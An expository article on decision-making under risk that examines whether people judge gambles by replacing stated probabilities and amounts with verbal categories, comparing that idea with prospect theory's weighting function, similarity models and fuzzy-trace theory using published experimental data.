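# Replacing numerical probabilities with verbal concepts when judging gambles

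## Gambles, risk attitudes and the idea that a concept stands in for a number

Research on risky choice examines how people value options with uncertain outcomes. Psychologists and economists usually study it with simple gambles, in which an experimenter offers an amount of money and gives the numerical probability of winning or losing it. Most theories start from that stated probability. Some researchers propose that people often judge a gamble by substitution, which means using a concept such as "small chance" or "a lot of money" in place of the number. *Decision Structure of Risky Choice* (Wubin and Ren, 2017) distinguishes the number 0.1 from the concept "small probability".

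A 5% chance of $100 and a certain $5 pay the same on average. Someone who thinks of them as "a small chance of a lot of money" and "a little money for certain" can't tell from those words that they are equal, and may prefer the gamble because $5 seems hardly worth having and a small chance is still a chance. The phrase "a small chance of a lot of money" also fits a 3% chance of $100 and an 8% chance of $150 equally well, though the first pays $3 on average and the second $12.

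### Measuring an attitude to risk

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. For the 5% chance of $100, it is 0.05 × $100 + 0.95 × $0, or $5. A person's certainty equivalent is the sure amount they find exactly as good as the gamble. A person is risk-seeking in that choice if their certainty equivalent is above the expected value, and risk-averse if it is below. Losses count as negative amounts, so someone who would pay up to $8 to escape a 5% chance of losing $100 has a certainty equivalent of −$8. They are risk-averse because this is below the gamble's expected value of −$5.

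The best-known measurements come from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), which revised their earlier theory of risky choice. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory. A computer showed each student a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list of seven amounts then narrowed the range. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest amount rejected, so students never had to name a price themselves. The screen also displayed each gamble's expected value, so students could see it even when their choices departed from it.

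The results form the fourfold pattern, in which people are risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk averse for likely gains and unlikely losses. In *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, Tversky and Wakker (1995) illustrate each case with one gamble from the 1992 data.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Risk-seeking |
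| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Risk-averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Risk-averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Risk-seeking |

Tversky and Kahneman found the whole pattern in 22 of the 25 individual students, with some variation from choice to choice, so the pattern in the medians did not come from combining consistently bold students with consistently cautious ones. A student's caution about likely gains was almost unrelated to that student's caution about unlikely losses, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded from this that there is no general trait of risk aversion.

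The students received $25 whatever they chose, so they may not have tried very hard. Tversky and Kahneman address this concern by citing an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata at Beijing University, in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at those stakes, the Beijing students on average priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

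Economists had an older explanation for why people both gamble and insure. Friedman and Savage in 1948, and Markowitz in 1952, assumed that the usefulness of an extra dollar falls over some ranges of money and rises over others, so a person could be cautious about one sum and bold about another. Tversky and Wakker object that the fourfold pattern appears over a wide range of payoffs, so changes in that usefulness at particular sums cannot produce it. The two gain gambles in the table illustrate the problem, since both pay $100 or nothing and differ only in probability.

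### The weighting function

Tversky and Kahneman therefore put the bend in the probabilities. In their account each outcome counts in proportion to a decision weight, and a probability weighting function gives the weight that each stated probability carries. For a gamble with a single gain they fitted this curve:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability and g sets how far the curve bends. When g = 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimate of g across the students was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 5% chance of a gain, 0.05 to the power 0.61 is 0.161, and 0.95 to the same power is 0.969. Their sum is 1.130, which raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.222. The weight is 0.161 divided by 1.222, or 0.13.

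So a stated 5% carries a weight of 0.13. The same steps give w(0.01) = 0.055, w(0.5) = 0.42 and w(0.9) = 0.71. The formula overweights small probabilities and underweights medium and large ones. If a person takes money at face value, the weight of 0.13 makes a 5% chance of $100 worth $13, close to the observed $14. The full model also values large sums at slightly less than face value, which lowers the figure to about $10, so the fit to any single gamble is loose. The weight for 1% is less reliable than the others because Tversky and Kahneman vouch for their formula only between 5% and 95%. They warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

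The bend is visible in the median certainty equivalents for a chance of winning $100. Raising the chance from zero to 5% added $14, and raising it from 95% to certainty added $22. Raising it from 25% to 50%, a step five times as large, added only $11. Tversky and Kahneman call this diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability matters more near impossibility or certainty than in between.

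In *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that the average matches diminishing sensitivity to probabilities. But the estimates vary a great deal between studies, and much of that variation is unexplained. *Unusual Estimates of Probability Weighting Functions* (2023) derives probability weighting curves entirely from choices between two options, without pricing or matching tasks and without assuming a formula in advance. These curves contradict the usual shape, which is steep at both ends and flat in the middle. Part of the usual shape may therefore come from how experimenters ask people about gambles, and an account of why people overweight small probabilities has to allow for that.

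### What the curve leaves open

A decision weight is a number that researchers infer from people's choices. People choose as if a 5% probability had a weight of 0.13, but the weight doesn't explain why. In *What are we weighting for?*, Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020) note that Tversky and Kahneman offered no mechanism for their formula and picked it because it fits. They then derive nearly the same curve from a different starting point, which doesn't involve words or concepts. An experimenter knows the odds of a gamble exactly, but a participant may doubt the experimenter's sincerity or be unsure of having understood the rules, and so may allow for a wider spread of outcomes. Peters and colleagues drew one bell curve for the experimenter and another for the participant, 1.64 times as wide and shifted slightly to one side. When they plotted the cumulative probabilities of one against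 those of the other, the result closely matched Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve.

Substitution is another possible explanation. Suppose a person treats every probability from 1% to 10% as "a small chance" and every probability from 90% to 99% as "a very good chance". Suppose also that, when making decisions, the person replaces every probability in a category with a single stand-in value, 0.13 for the small chance and 0.75 for the very good one. A 5% chance of winning $100 is then worth $13 to this person, and a 95% chance is worth $75. The person is risk-seeking in the first gamble and risk-averse in the second, without liking or disliking risk itself. If the gains become losses, the values become −$13 and −$75, which are risk-averse and risk-seeking respectively, so the two stand-in values produce all four cells.

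In Tversky and Kahneman's scheme, replacing a numerical probability with a verbal concept would happen before any weighting. They divide a choice into a framing phase, in which a person forms a mental picture of the options, and a valuation phase, in which the person assigns a value to that picture. The weighting function belongs to the valuation phase. They say that no formal theory of framing is available.

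The 1992 figures allow a rough check of the simple version with two categories, and they count against it. If people treated both 1% and 10% as just "a small chance", they should value the two gambles equally. The median certainty equivalent was $10 for a 1% chance of $200 and $20 for a 10% chance, so a tenfold increase in probability only doubled the value. For losses of $200, the figures were −$3 and −$23, which is much closer to proportional.

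The results for amounts are equally mixed. Doubling the prize on a 1% chance from $200 to $400 raised the median answer only from $10 to $12, as one would expect if people treated both prizes as "a lot of money", but doubling the loss moved it from −$3 to −$14. A defender of substitution can add finer categories, such as "hardly any chance", but each addition makes the idea harder to refute. This check is suggestive at most, because the medians come from 25 people whose answers to a repeated gamble correlated at only 0.55 between sessions.

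### Two forerunners

The idea that people rework a gamble before they value it goes back to the first version of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. They described an editing phase in which people simplify the gamble, for example by rounding. A person offered a 49% chance of $101 would probably treat it as an even chance of $100. People might also treat an extremely unlikely outcome as impossible.

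Rounding of this kind changes the expected value of that gamble only slightly, from $49.49 to $50, and the result is still a number on the same scale. It also does not favour small probabilities, since a person can round down as easily as up. Discarding is closer to substitution, because it puts a whole range of tiny probabilities into one category and treats them all as zero. But discarding makes people ignore long shots, and the fourfold pattern requires them to overvalue long shots. By 1992 the equations did not include these shortcuts. Tversky and Kahneman still believed that people use them, but thought them ill suited to formal analysis because their use depends on the wording of the problem, the method of asking and the context.

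The other forerunner comes from research on judgment. In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) argue that people faced with a difficult question often answer an easier one instead, usually without noticing. They call this attribute substitution, in which a person who has to assess one property assesses another that comes to mind more readily.

Kahneman and Frederick's leading example is a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. Graduate students in psychology read a sketch of "Tom W.", a tidy, rather mechanical young man, and ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. A second group ranked the fields by how much Tom resembled a typical student there, and the two sets of rankings correlated at 0.98. A third group, which saw no sketch, estimated each field's share of all graduate students. The likelihood rankings correlated at −0.63 with these estimates,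 although the psychology students knew that the sketch came from unreliable tests and that the size of a field was the better guide. They had apparently judged resemblance instead of likelihood. Lack of skill doesn't explain such errors well. Kahneman and Frederick recall a 1969 survey of 84 people at psychology meetings, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. Their quick guesses about samples were wrong on problems that most of them could have solved with a short calculation.

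A survey on oil pollution is closer to the case of gambles, because its questions included a number. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what their household would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman thinks people based their answers on their feeling about a single drowning bird, so the number of birds had no effect. Economists who favour such surveys have found some sensitivity to quantity in other studies, and the dispute continues.

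Neither example establishes anything about gambles, because resemblance is a different property from probability, whereas "a small chance" is a coarser version of the probability the experimenter stated. Kahneman and Frederick do provide a precedent for capable people reaching a judgment that hardly uses the relevant number, when that number is available or even in front of them.

### Describing, remembering and deciding

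Discussions of substitution easily confuse three claims. The first is that people describe numbers in words. This is plainly true, but it does not by itself affect choice. A bookmaker may use "long shot" for a horse with a 5% chance of winning and still offer the exact fair odds of 19 to 1.

People may also remember numbers as categories. An hour after the choice, a person may recall that the chance was small but not whether it was 4% or 6%. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a theory of memory and reasoning, such remembered meanings play a large part in decisions. But forgetting cannot by itself explain the fourfold pattern in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, because the percentages were on the screen while the students chose.

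The remaining claim, that people decide by the category, is the only one that bears directly on risk attitudes. It is also by far the most open to refutation. If a person decides by "small chance", then replacing 4% with 6% should not change the certainty equivalent, but a change of the same size that crosses into another category should make it jump. Rewording the gamble should also be able to change the choice even if every number stays the same. Evidence about vocabulary and memory is still somewhat useful here, since people cannot decide by a category they do not have. But a study in which people match phrases to percentages does not measure certainty equivalents, so it cannot show risk aversion or risk seeking, which are differences between a certainty equivalent and an expected value.

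## Theory: sorting probabilities and amounts into small, medium and large

The claim that people decide by category can be tested only if the categories are listed and each is given a stand-in value. Wubin and Ren do this for probabilities. They think people cannot build a continuous and accurate mental scale of probability, and so use a few ordered concepts instead. They imagine a child who first learns that 0 means gaining nothing and 1 means gaining everything, and later adds "near to zero", "near to one" and something in between. The child then sorts each new probability into one of these five categories.

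To explain the weighting function, Wubin and Ren attach numbers to the three middle concepts. Probabilities from 0 to 0.35 count as small, and a person replaces them with 0.3. Those from 0.35 to 0.7 count as intermediate and become 0.5, and those from 0.7 to 1 count as large and become 0.7. Impossibility and certainty stay at 0 and 1. Wubin and Ren assumed these figures rather than estimating them from people's choices. The rest of their paper uses only the order of the categories.

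### A $100 prize

The following example applies Wubin and Ren's numbers to two gambles, which they do not do themselves, and takes money at face value. A person offered a 5% chance of $100 replaces 0.05 with 0.3 and values the gamble at $30. Its expected value is $5, so the person is strongly risk-seeking. The same person replaces 0.9 with 0.7 and values a 90% chance of $100 at $70, which is risk-averse because the expected value is $90.

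Wubin and Ren discuss only gains, but losses reverse both results, which completes the fourfold pattern. A 5% chance of losing $100 counts as −$30, which is below its expected value of −$5, so the judgment is risk-averse. A 90% chance counts as −$70, which is above its expected value of −$90, so the judgment is risk-seeking.

If a category has the stand-in value s, a person values a chance p of gaining x at sx, which differs from the expected value by (s − p)x. Within a category, people therefore overvalue gains whose probability is below s and undervalue gains whose probability is above it. For losses the difference is −(s − p)x, so risk aversion and risk seeking are reversed.

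In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec explains the fourfold pattern in much the same way, but with a smooth curve that overweights probabilities below one fixed point and underweights those above it. With categories, each stand-in value acts as a fixed point. On Wubin and Ren's numbers, a person is risk-seeking for gains below 30%, risk-averse between 30% and 35%, risk-seeking again from 35% to 50%, and risk-averse above that. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 switches from overweighting to underweighting only once, at about 34%. Wubin and Ren do not mention the extra reversals. Finding them in an experiment would be evidence for categories, because no smooth curve of the usual shape could explain them.

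### Choosing between two gambles

In Wubin and Ren's scheme, a person first compares two gambles by category, without arithmetic. If one gamble is in the higher category for both probability and prize, the person chooses it. If the gambles tie on one of these, the person chooses the gamble that is higher on the other. For example, a 10% chance of a medium prize and a 12% chance of a large one are both small chances, so the person chooses the gamble with the large prize.

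The choice is harder when one gamble has the better chance and the other the bigger prize, or when the gambles tie on both. The person then has to simplify further, either by sorting one of the attributes again or by calculating the expected values. Wubin and Ren call calculation the most efficient method, but it takes a lot of effort and does not help when the expected values are equal. They don't claim to know which method a person will use, and they use this uncertainty to explain why people sometimes reverse a preference between the same two gambles.

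A choice between a better chance and a bigger prize, such as a certain $5 or a 5% chance of $100, tests a person's attitude to risk, but the order of the categories allows either answer. Wubin and Ren also divide the time a decision takes into at least four parts: sorting the numbers, two stages of simplifying, and calculating, though they report no measurements of any of them.

Their evidence consists of paradoxes that others had already described. Maurice Allais published the best known in 1953. People tend to prefer 1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of 1 million removed from both options. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of rational choice, removing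 it should not change which option a person prefers.

Wubin and Ren have a natural explanation for the second choice: 10% and 11% are both small chances, so people can choose by the size of the prize. In the first choice, they argue, certainty outranks every chance in the gamble. But they sort 0.89 as intermediate in the first pair and as large in the second. This would affect the result if they applied their stand-in values here, which they do not. For someone who treats 1 million and 5 million alike, as "a lot of money", sorting 0.89 as intermediate makes the gamble's two chances of winning add up to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the certain million is better. If 0.89 is sorted as large, as their own ranges require, the chances add up to 1 and the options tie.

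Wubin and Ren also discuss Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Wubin and Ren conclude that people sort an unknown probability into the lowest category available. They infer this rule from the same choices it is meant to explain, so Ellsberg's results are not further evidence for it. They report no experiment and leave to future research whether people decide by numbers, by concepts or by both.

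### Amounts of money

In the theory, people sort amounts of money the same way, into small, medium and large amounts between the fixed points of zero and infinity. Wubin and Ren give no dollar ranges or stand-in values for amounts, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose someone treats sums from $20 to $1,000 as "some money", worth $300, and everything above $1,000 as "a lot of money", worth $3,000.

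If this person is offered a certain $2,000 or a 50% chance of $8,000, they see both prizes as "a lot of money". To them, the gamble is only a 50% chance of something the other option provides for sure, so they take the $2,000. The gamble's expected value is $4,000, so this choice is risk-averse, even though the person does not distort the 50% probability. With losses, the same person would gamble, because a certain loss of $2,000 is already "a lot of money" and a 50% chance of losing $8,000 leaves some hope of losing nothing.

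Flattening has this effect when the sure amount and the prize fall in the same category. When they fall in different categories, the person can become risk-seeking. For example, a certain $900 counts as "some money", or $300, while a 50% chance of $1,100 counts as half of $3,000. The person prefers the gamble, although its expected value is $550. As with probabilities, people overvalue prizes below their category's stand-in value and undervalue those above it.

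If a person sorts both the probability and the prize, the two distortions multiply. The person in this example values a 5% chance of any prize above $1,000 at 0.3 × $3,000, or $900. If they take sure amounts at face value, they are risk-seeking for prizes between $1,000 and $18,000, because the gamble's expected value is below $900, and risk-averse for larger prizes. So thinking of a gamble as "a small chance of a lot of money" does not always make it attractive. Someone who treats a $50,000 prize and a $5 million jackpot alike should find the jackpot poor value.

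Wubin and Ren also claim that sorting explains why the value people put on money generally rises more and more slowly as the sum grows. An open-ended top category does slow the rise, since extra money adds no value once a sum counts as "a lot". But a single extra dollar adds a great deal of value when it moves a sum into the next category. The claim can therefore hold only for the overall trend, and only if the stand-in values are suitably spaced.

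### Comparing the model with people's answers

Overweighting of small probabilities does not by itself favour substitution over other explanations. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) attributes it to blurred perception of probabilities, and *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) to the difficulty of comparing a gamble with sure payments. If people use fixed categories, their valuations should also stay flat within each category and jump at its boundaries. The three-category version can be tested against the median certainty equivalents that Tversky and Kahneman collected from their students.

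| Chance of winning or losing $100 | Size of expected value | Value with three categories | Median answer, gain | Median answer, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $30 | $14 | −$8 |
| 25% | $25 | $30 | $25 | −$23.50 |
| 50% | $50 | $50 | $36 | −$42 |
| 75% | $75 | $70 | $52 | −$63 |
| 95% | $95 | $70 | $78 | −$84 |

The students' answers don't show the plateaus that the model predicts. A 75% chance and a 95% chance are both "large", yet the students valued the second at $26 more. The difference between 50% and 75%, which fall in different categories, was only $16. The answers for losses also rise steadily. The model predicts that people will be risk-neutral about an even chance, whereas the students were risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses.

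The theory's predictions are least accurate for tiny probabilities. A 1% chance gets a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.055 on the fitted curve, so a 1% chance of $200 should be worth $60, but the students' median valuation was $10. The stand-in value for one chance in a million is also 0.3, so a one-in-a-million chance of $100 should be worth $30. *Probability Weighting Functions*, however, summarises the finding that people ignore very small probabilities altogether.

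Under the theory, raising the chance of winning $100 from 34% to 36% should add $20 to the gamble's value, while raising it from 36% to 69% should add nothing. The 1992 experiment doesn't test this jump at 0.35 directly, because the nearest probabilities it used are 25% and 50%.

Categories for amounts have a similar problem. The students gave nearly equal answers for a 1% chance of $200 and a 1% chance of $400, which fits the idea that they put both amounts in the same category. But at 99% the medians were $188 and $377, so doubling the prize about doubled the answer. If a single value stood in for both prizes, the answers at 99% would have been nearly equal too. Perhaps people sort amounts into categories only when the chance of getting them is remote, but that is an extra assumption.

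The model does better when both outcomes are gains. For a gamble that pays either $50 or $100, a person who replaces both probabilities should answer $65, $75 and $85 when the chance of the $100 is 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were $59, $71 and $83. This success depends on the two stand-in values adding up to 1, but stand-in values don't always do so. In an extreme case with ten equally likely prizes from $91 to $100, each 10% chance counts as 0.3, so the gamble's value under the model is $286.50, nearly three times its best prize. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 theory avoids this problem by weighting the chance of winning at least a given amount.

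The most awkward prediction is that a person should not care whether they get a 5% or a 30% chance of the same prize, because both chances count as 0.3. Hardly anyone would be indifferent, and *Probability Weighting Functions* lists as an established fact that people do not choose an obviously worse option. In a less obvious choice that Prelec studied in 1990, and that Tversky and Kahneman cite, most people preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. This also conflicts with the theory. If both chances count as 0.3, people should prefer the chance of $30,000, or be indifferent if both prizes are "a lot of money".

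### Repairs and what they cost

A version with finer categories would no longer treat 5% and 30% as equal. Tee and Taylor (2020), in *A Quantized Representation of Probability in the Brain*, tested this version with roulette wheels partly coloured gold. Participants chose between one wheel and a set of two or three wheels, all of which had to stop on gold to win. Each person made between 600 and 1,000 choices, while a computer adjusted the single wheel to find the point at which they chose it as often as the set. Tee and Taylor fitted a smooth weighting curve to each person's choices, along with versions of that curve cut into steps of equal height. Sixteen steps fitted best for 59 of the 76 people in the analysis. In 100 simulations of a person with an almost perfectly smooth curve, their method never misclassified the person as having 16 steps.

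This is the most direct evidence for steps, but it concerns a different task. The participants judged coloured areas by eye and never saw a percentage, so the steps may reflect the limits of their eyesight. Sixteen steps are also far more than the three categories of small, medium and large, and it is hard to imagine a separate everyday phrase for each. Steps this small are difficult to detect when people's answers vary from day to day. With 16 equal steps, each jump changes the value of a $100 gamble by only $6.25. With 64 steps or more, Tee and Taylor could no longer tell a stepped curve from a smooth one.

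Boundaries may also differ between people, as the positions of the steps did in Tee and Taylor's results. Suppose everyone uses 0.3 for small chances and 0.5 for intermediate ones, but each person's boundary lies somewhere between 20% and 50%. The average weight then rises smoothly from 0.3 to 0.5, even though each individual's weight jumps. A smooth average is therefore not evidence against categories, and researchers have to collect many choices from each person. This explanation works less well for the 1992 figures, which are medians. If people differed only in their boundaries, the median would stay at 0.3 until the probability had passed half of those boundaries, and then jump to 0.5. The stand-in values would have to differ between people too, which would give the model so many free parameters that group data could hardly contradict it.

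The boundaries may even move for the same person. In Tee and Taylor's analysis, 46 of the 76 people treated the same probability differently depending on whether it was the larger or the smaller one in the set. This fits Wubin and Ren's idea that people sort again when a first attempt leaves a tie. A 30% chance may well look "medium" next to a 5% chance. But if the boundaries depend on the comparison, nobody can predict where the jumps will be unless the theory includes a rule for sorting again.

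Finally, people could return to the numbers when the categories tie. This would explain how they choose between a 5% and a 30% chance, and it is plausible because people can easily see that 30 is more than 5. It does not help when people price each gamble separately, because then there is no tie to notice. It also removes the plateaus from direct choices, where they would be easiest to find. Unless the theory specifies when people switch to the numbers, its defenders can attribute any response that tracks the numbers to calculation and any that doesn't to categories.

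Decision times offer some protection against this. If people go back to the numbers after a tie, choosing between a 5% and a 30% chance of the same prize should take noticeably longer than choosing between 5% and 40%. A gradual increase in decision time as the chances get closer would not be enough, because many theories predict that. The theory could also specify that going back to the numbers depends on the stakes. Adriani and Sonderegger (2019) assume that thinking takes effort and that people save it for decisions that matter. For categories, this would mean that people use "a small chance" for trivial sums and look at the percentage when a lot depends on it. An experimenter could test that by scaling up all the prizes.

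### Weights that jump only at the ends

Some economists use jumps without plateaus. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), in *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, proposed a model in which people give extra weight to the best and the worst possible outcome and otherwise follow the probabilities. For a single prize, the weight of any probability p between 0 and 1 is

w(p) = b + (1 − b − c)p

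where b is the extra weight on winning and c the extra weight on not winning. Impossibility still has a weight of 0 and certainty a weight of 1. The weight therefore jumps as soon as winning becomes possible, rises in a straight line, and jumps again when winning becomes certain.

With b = 0.1 and c = 0.2, values chosen here for illustration, a 5% chance of $100 is worth $13.50 and a 95% chance is worth $76.50. The students' medians were $14 and $78. Two parameters thus reproduce risk seeking for unlikely gains and risk aversion for likely ones. People in this model remain sensitive to the stated probability, so they never value 5% and 30% chances of the same prize equally. The model is simple enough to be practical, and Wang (2017) used it to build a quick method of measuring people's weighting functions. It resembles substitution only at the ends of the probability scale, where "impossible"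 and "certain" are categories of their own.

The straight line does not fit some choices. Prelec's respondents preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000, but they also mostly preferred a 32% chance of $20,000 plus a 1% chance of $30,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. In the first choice, going from a 1% to a 2% chance of $20,000 mattered more to them than raising the prize on a 1% chance from $20,000 to $30,000. In the second, raising the prize mattered more than going from 33% to 34%. As Tversky and Kahneman point out, one percentage point must therefore weigh more near zero than in the thirties, whereas a straight line gives it the same weight in both places.

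### Similar numbers instead of shared categories

In another family of models, people also disregard some differences between numbers, but which differences they disregard depends on the two gambles they are comparing. Rubinstein (1988) started this line of work with *Similarity and decision-making under risk*, which was the first application of similarity in economics, according to Aizpurua, Nieto and Uriarte. In Rubinstein's account, people choose by judging whether the two prizes are similar and whether the two probabilities are similar.

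In *Similarity Judgments, Violations of Stationarity, and Reflection Effects in Intertemporal Choice*, Leland (2000) proposes that people first check whether they clearly prefer one gamble. If they don't, they look for one that is at least as good in every respect. If there is none, they compare prizes and probabilities for similarity. In a choice between a 90% chance of $3,000 and a 45% chance of $6,000, the prizes and the chances of winning both differ noticeably but favour different gambles, so comparing them doesn't decide the choice. The chances of getting nothing, 10% and 55%, also differ noticeably, and this favours the $3,000. If the chances of winning are instead 2% and 1%, they look similar, as do the 98% and 99% chances of getting nothing. Only the prizes then differ noticeably, so people take the $6,000.

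Many people do switch in this way, although expected utility theory rules it out because the ratio between the two chances stays the same. For losses, Leland's procedure reverses both choices, as people also tend to do. The explanation works only if people judge similarity by the difference between probabilities. If they went by the ratio, 2% and 1% would seem as far apart as 90% and 45%. Leland assumes that people choose at random when the comparisons conflict or decide nothing, which is easier to test than a switch to some unspecified strategy. *Generalized Similarity Judgments* (1994), which presents an earlier version of the model, offers similarity as an alternative explanation for much of the evidence behind prospect theory's curves.

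Judging numbers by similarity and sorting them into fixed categories give different results for some pairs. A boundary at 35% separates 34% from 36%, which most people would call similar, and groups 5% with 30%, which few people would. The two approaches also differ on whether preferences can be circular. If each category has a fixed stand-in value, every gamble has a single worth, so a person who prefers B to A and C to B must also prefer C to A. With similarity, A can be similar to B and B to C without A being similar to C. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, names such imperfect discrimination as one source of circular preferences.

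Suppose a person sees chances less than five percentage points apart as similar but notices any difference of $8 or more. Gamble A is a 40% chance of $100, B a 36% chance of $108, and C a 32% chance of $116. Under Leland's procedure, the person chooses B over A and C over B, because the chances in each pair look similar and the chosen gamble has the bigger prize. But the chances in A and C are eight points apart, so the person chooses A over C for its lower risk of getting nothing. With Wubin and Ren's stand-in values, and money at face value, the gambles are worth $50, $54 and $34.80, so the person would always choose B over A and A over C.

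## Theory: reducing a gamble to some or none

According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people also decide by category, but the most important distinction is whether an option could leave them with nothing. A 5% chance of $100 and a 95% chance of $100 both become "some money or no money", while a certain $5 becomes "some money".

### Gist and verbatim representations

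A person who reads about a gamble forms two kinds of mental representation. A verbatim representation keeps the exact words and numbers, and a gist representation keeps their essential meaning. *A new intuitionism* (Reyna, 2012) argues that people form both in parallel and store them separately. Psychologists used to think that people extract the gist from the exact words and then forget the words.

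The evidence for this comes from memory experiments. People who read "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table" may later believe that they also read "The bird is under the table". Soon after reading, people's tendency to make such mistakes was unrelated to how well they remembered the original sentences. If they had extracted the gist from their memory of the words, the two should have been positively correlated. They were a week later, and Reyna's explanation is that by then people recognised both the original and the inferred sentences by their gist.

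These experiments don't involve gambles, but they suggest how gist could affect choices like those Tversky and Kahneman's students made. If people form a gist straight away, they can base their choice on it even while the numbers are still on the screen.

In Reyna's account, most adults start with the simplest gist and use a more precise representation only if the simplest one doesn't distinguish the options. Adults do this more than children. To form a preference, people also need a value from long-term memory, such as "some money is better than none". Someone who didn't care about money could form the same gist and still have no preference.

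### Three levels of detail

In *Process Modeling of Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, Broniatowski and Reyna (2016) distinguish three levels of representation and apply them to a choice between $180 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $250 and a 10% chance of nothing.

At the categorical level, the choice is between "some money" and "some money or no money". Most people would take the $180, because it offers some money without the possibility of none. Broniatowski and Reyna use geometry to categorize outcomes. They represent each outcome as a point on a plane, with the amount of money on one axis and its probability on the other. If a point belongs to more than one category, people prefer the narrowest. A 10% chance of $0 therefore counts as "possibility of no money", even though it also lies within the wider region for "possibility of some money".

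The ordinal level compares options using "more" and "less". The $180 option offers less money than the $250 option but more chance of getting it. An option wins at this level only if it is at least as good as the other in both respects and better in one, so neither wins here.

At the interval level, people use the exact numbers to compare expected values. The gamble is worth 0.90 × $250, or $225, which is more than $180. Broniatowski and Reyna include no weighting function at this level, so a person who used only the interval level would be risk-neutral.

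### From votes to percentages

The three levels can point to different options, so Broniatowski and Reyna give each level a vote. They count a vote for the safer option as −1, a vote for the riskier one as +1 and no preference as 0. In the example, the categorical vote is −1, the ordinal vote is 0 and the interval vote is +1. The probability P that a person takes the riskier option is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b))

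where x is the list of three votes and a is the list of their weights. To get a·x, one multiplies each vote by its weight and adds up the results. Larger weights make people's choices more predictable when the votes agree. The parameter b is a general inclination towards risk, which Broniatowski and Reyna connect with personality traits such as sensation seeking. When it is positive, people lean towards the larger reward in the riskier option.

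If all three weights are 1, the votes in the example add up to −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. Broniatowski and Reyna assume a slight taste for risk, b = 0.25. The formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^−0.25), or 0.56, so the theory predicts that 56% of people will take the gamble and 44% the $180.

This result doesn't fit easily with the rule that people start with the simplest gist and stop once it separates the options. Here the categorical level already separates them, so someone following the rule strictly would take the $180. In the formula, the exact numbers count as much as the gist unless the weights differ. With a weight of 2 on the categorical vote, the share who gamble falls to 32%, which fits better with Reyna's claim that gist usually dominates.

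Another weakness is that a vote doesn't reflect how much better one option is than the other. With the original weights, the formula predicts that 56% will choose the gamble whether the sure amount is $180 or $224, because the gamble has the higher expected value in both cases. At $226 the interval vote goes to the sure amount, and the predicted share falls to 15%. Real choices presumably change more gradually.

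### Fitting the model to framing experiments

Broniatowski and Reyna tested the formula mainly on framing effects, in which people's choices change when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most take the certain option. Another group chooses between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. Most of this group choose the gamble, although the options have the same outcomes as the first group's.

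In the first version, the gist is that saving some people is better than perhaps saving none, which favours the certain option. In the second version, the gamble offers a chance that nobody dies, which is better than some people dying for certain. The expected values are equal and the ordinal comparison is inconclusive, so only the categorical comparison favours either option. With a = 0.89 and b = 0.22, which Broniatowski and Reyna estimated from earlier experiments, the formula predicts that 34% of people will gamble in the first version and 75% in the second.

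They then compared four versions of the model by fitting them to 88 pairs of problems from published experiments. The two scores in the table, AIC and BIC, reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Version | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Null: both options are equally likely | 14,982 | 14,987 |
| One average value each for a and b | 13,676 | 13,715 |
| a and b differ between groups of experiments | 13,409 | 13,510 |
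| Saturated: separate values for every experiment | 13,491 | 14,049 |

The version with groups did best. It let a depend on the experimental design and the mathematics scores of the participants' country, and it let b depend on the participants' age, their nationality and the type of problem. Its advantage over the saturated version suggests that a and b vary in an orderly way. But none of the four versions is a rival theory. Broniatowski and Reyna say that their model outperforms prospect theory because prospect theory predicts only which option most people will choose. Researchers could remove that difference by adding the same kind of logistic formula to prospect theory, but the comparison does not include such a version.

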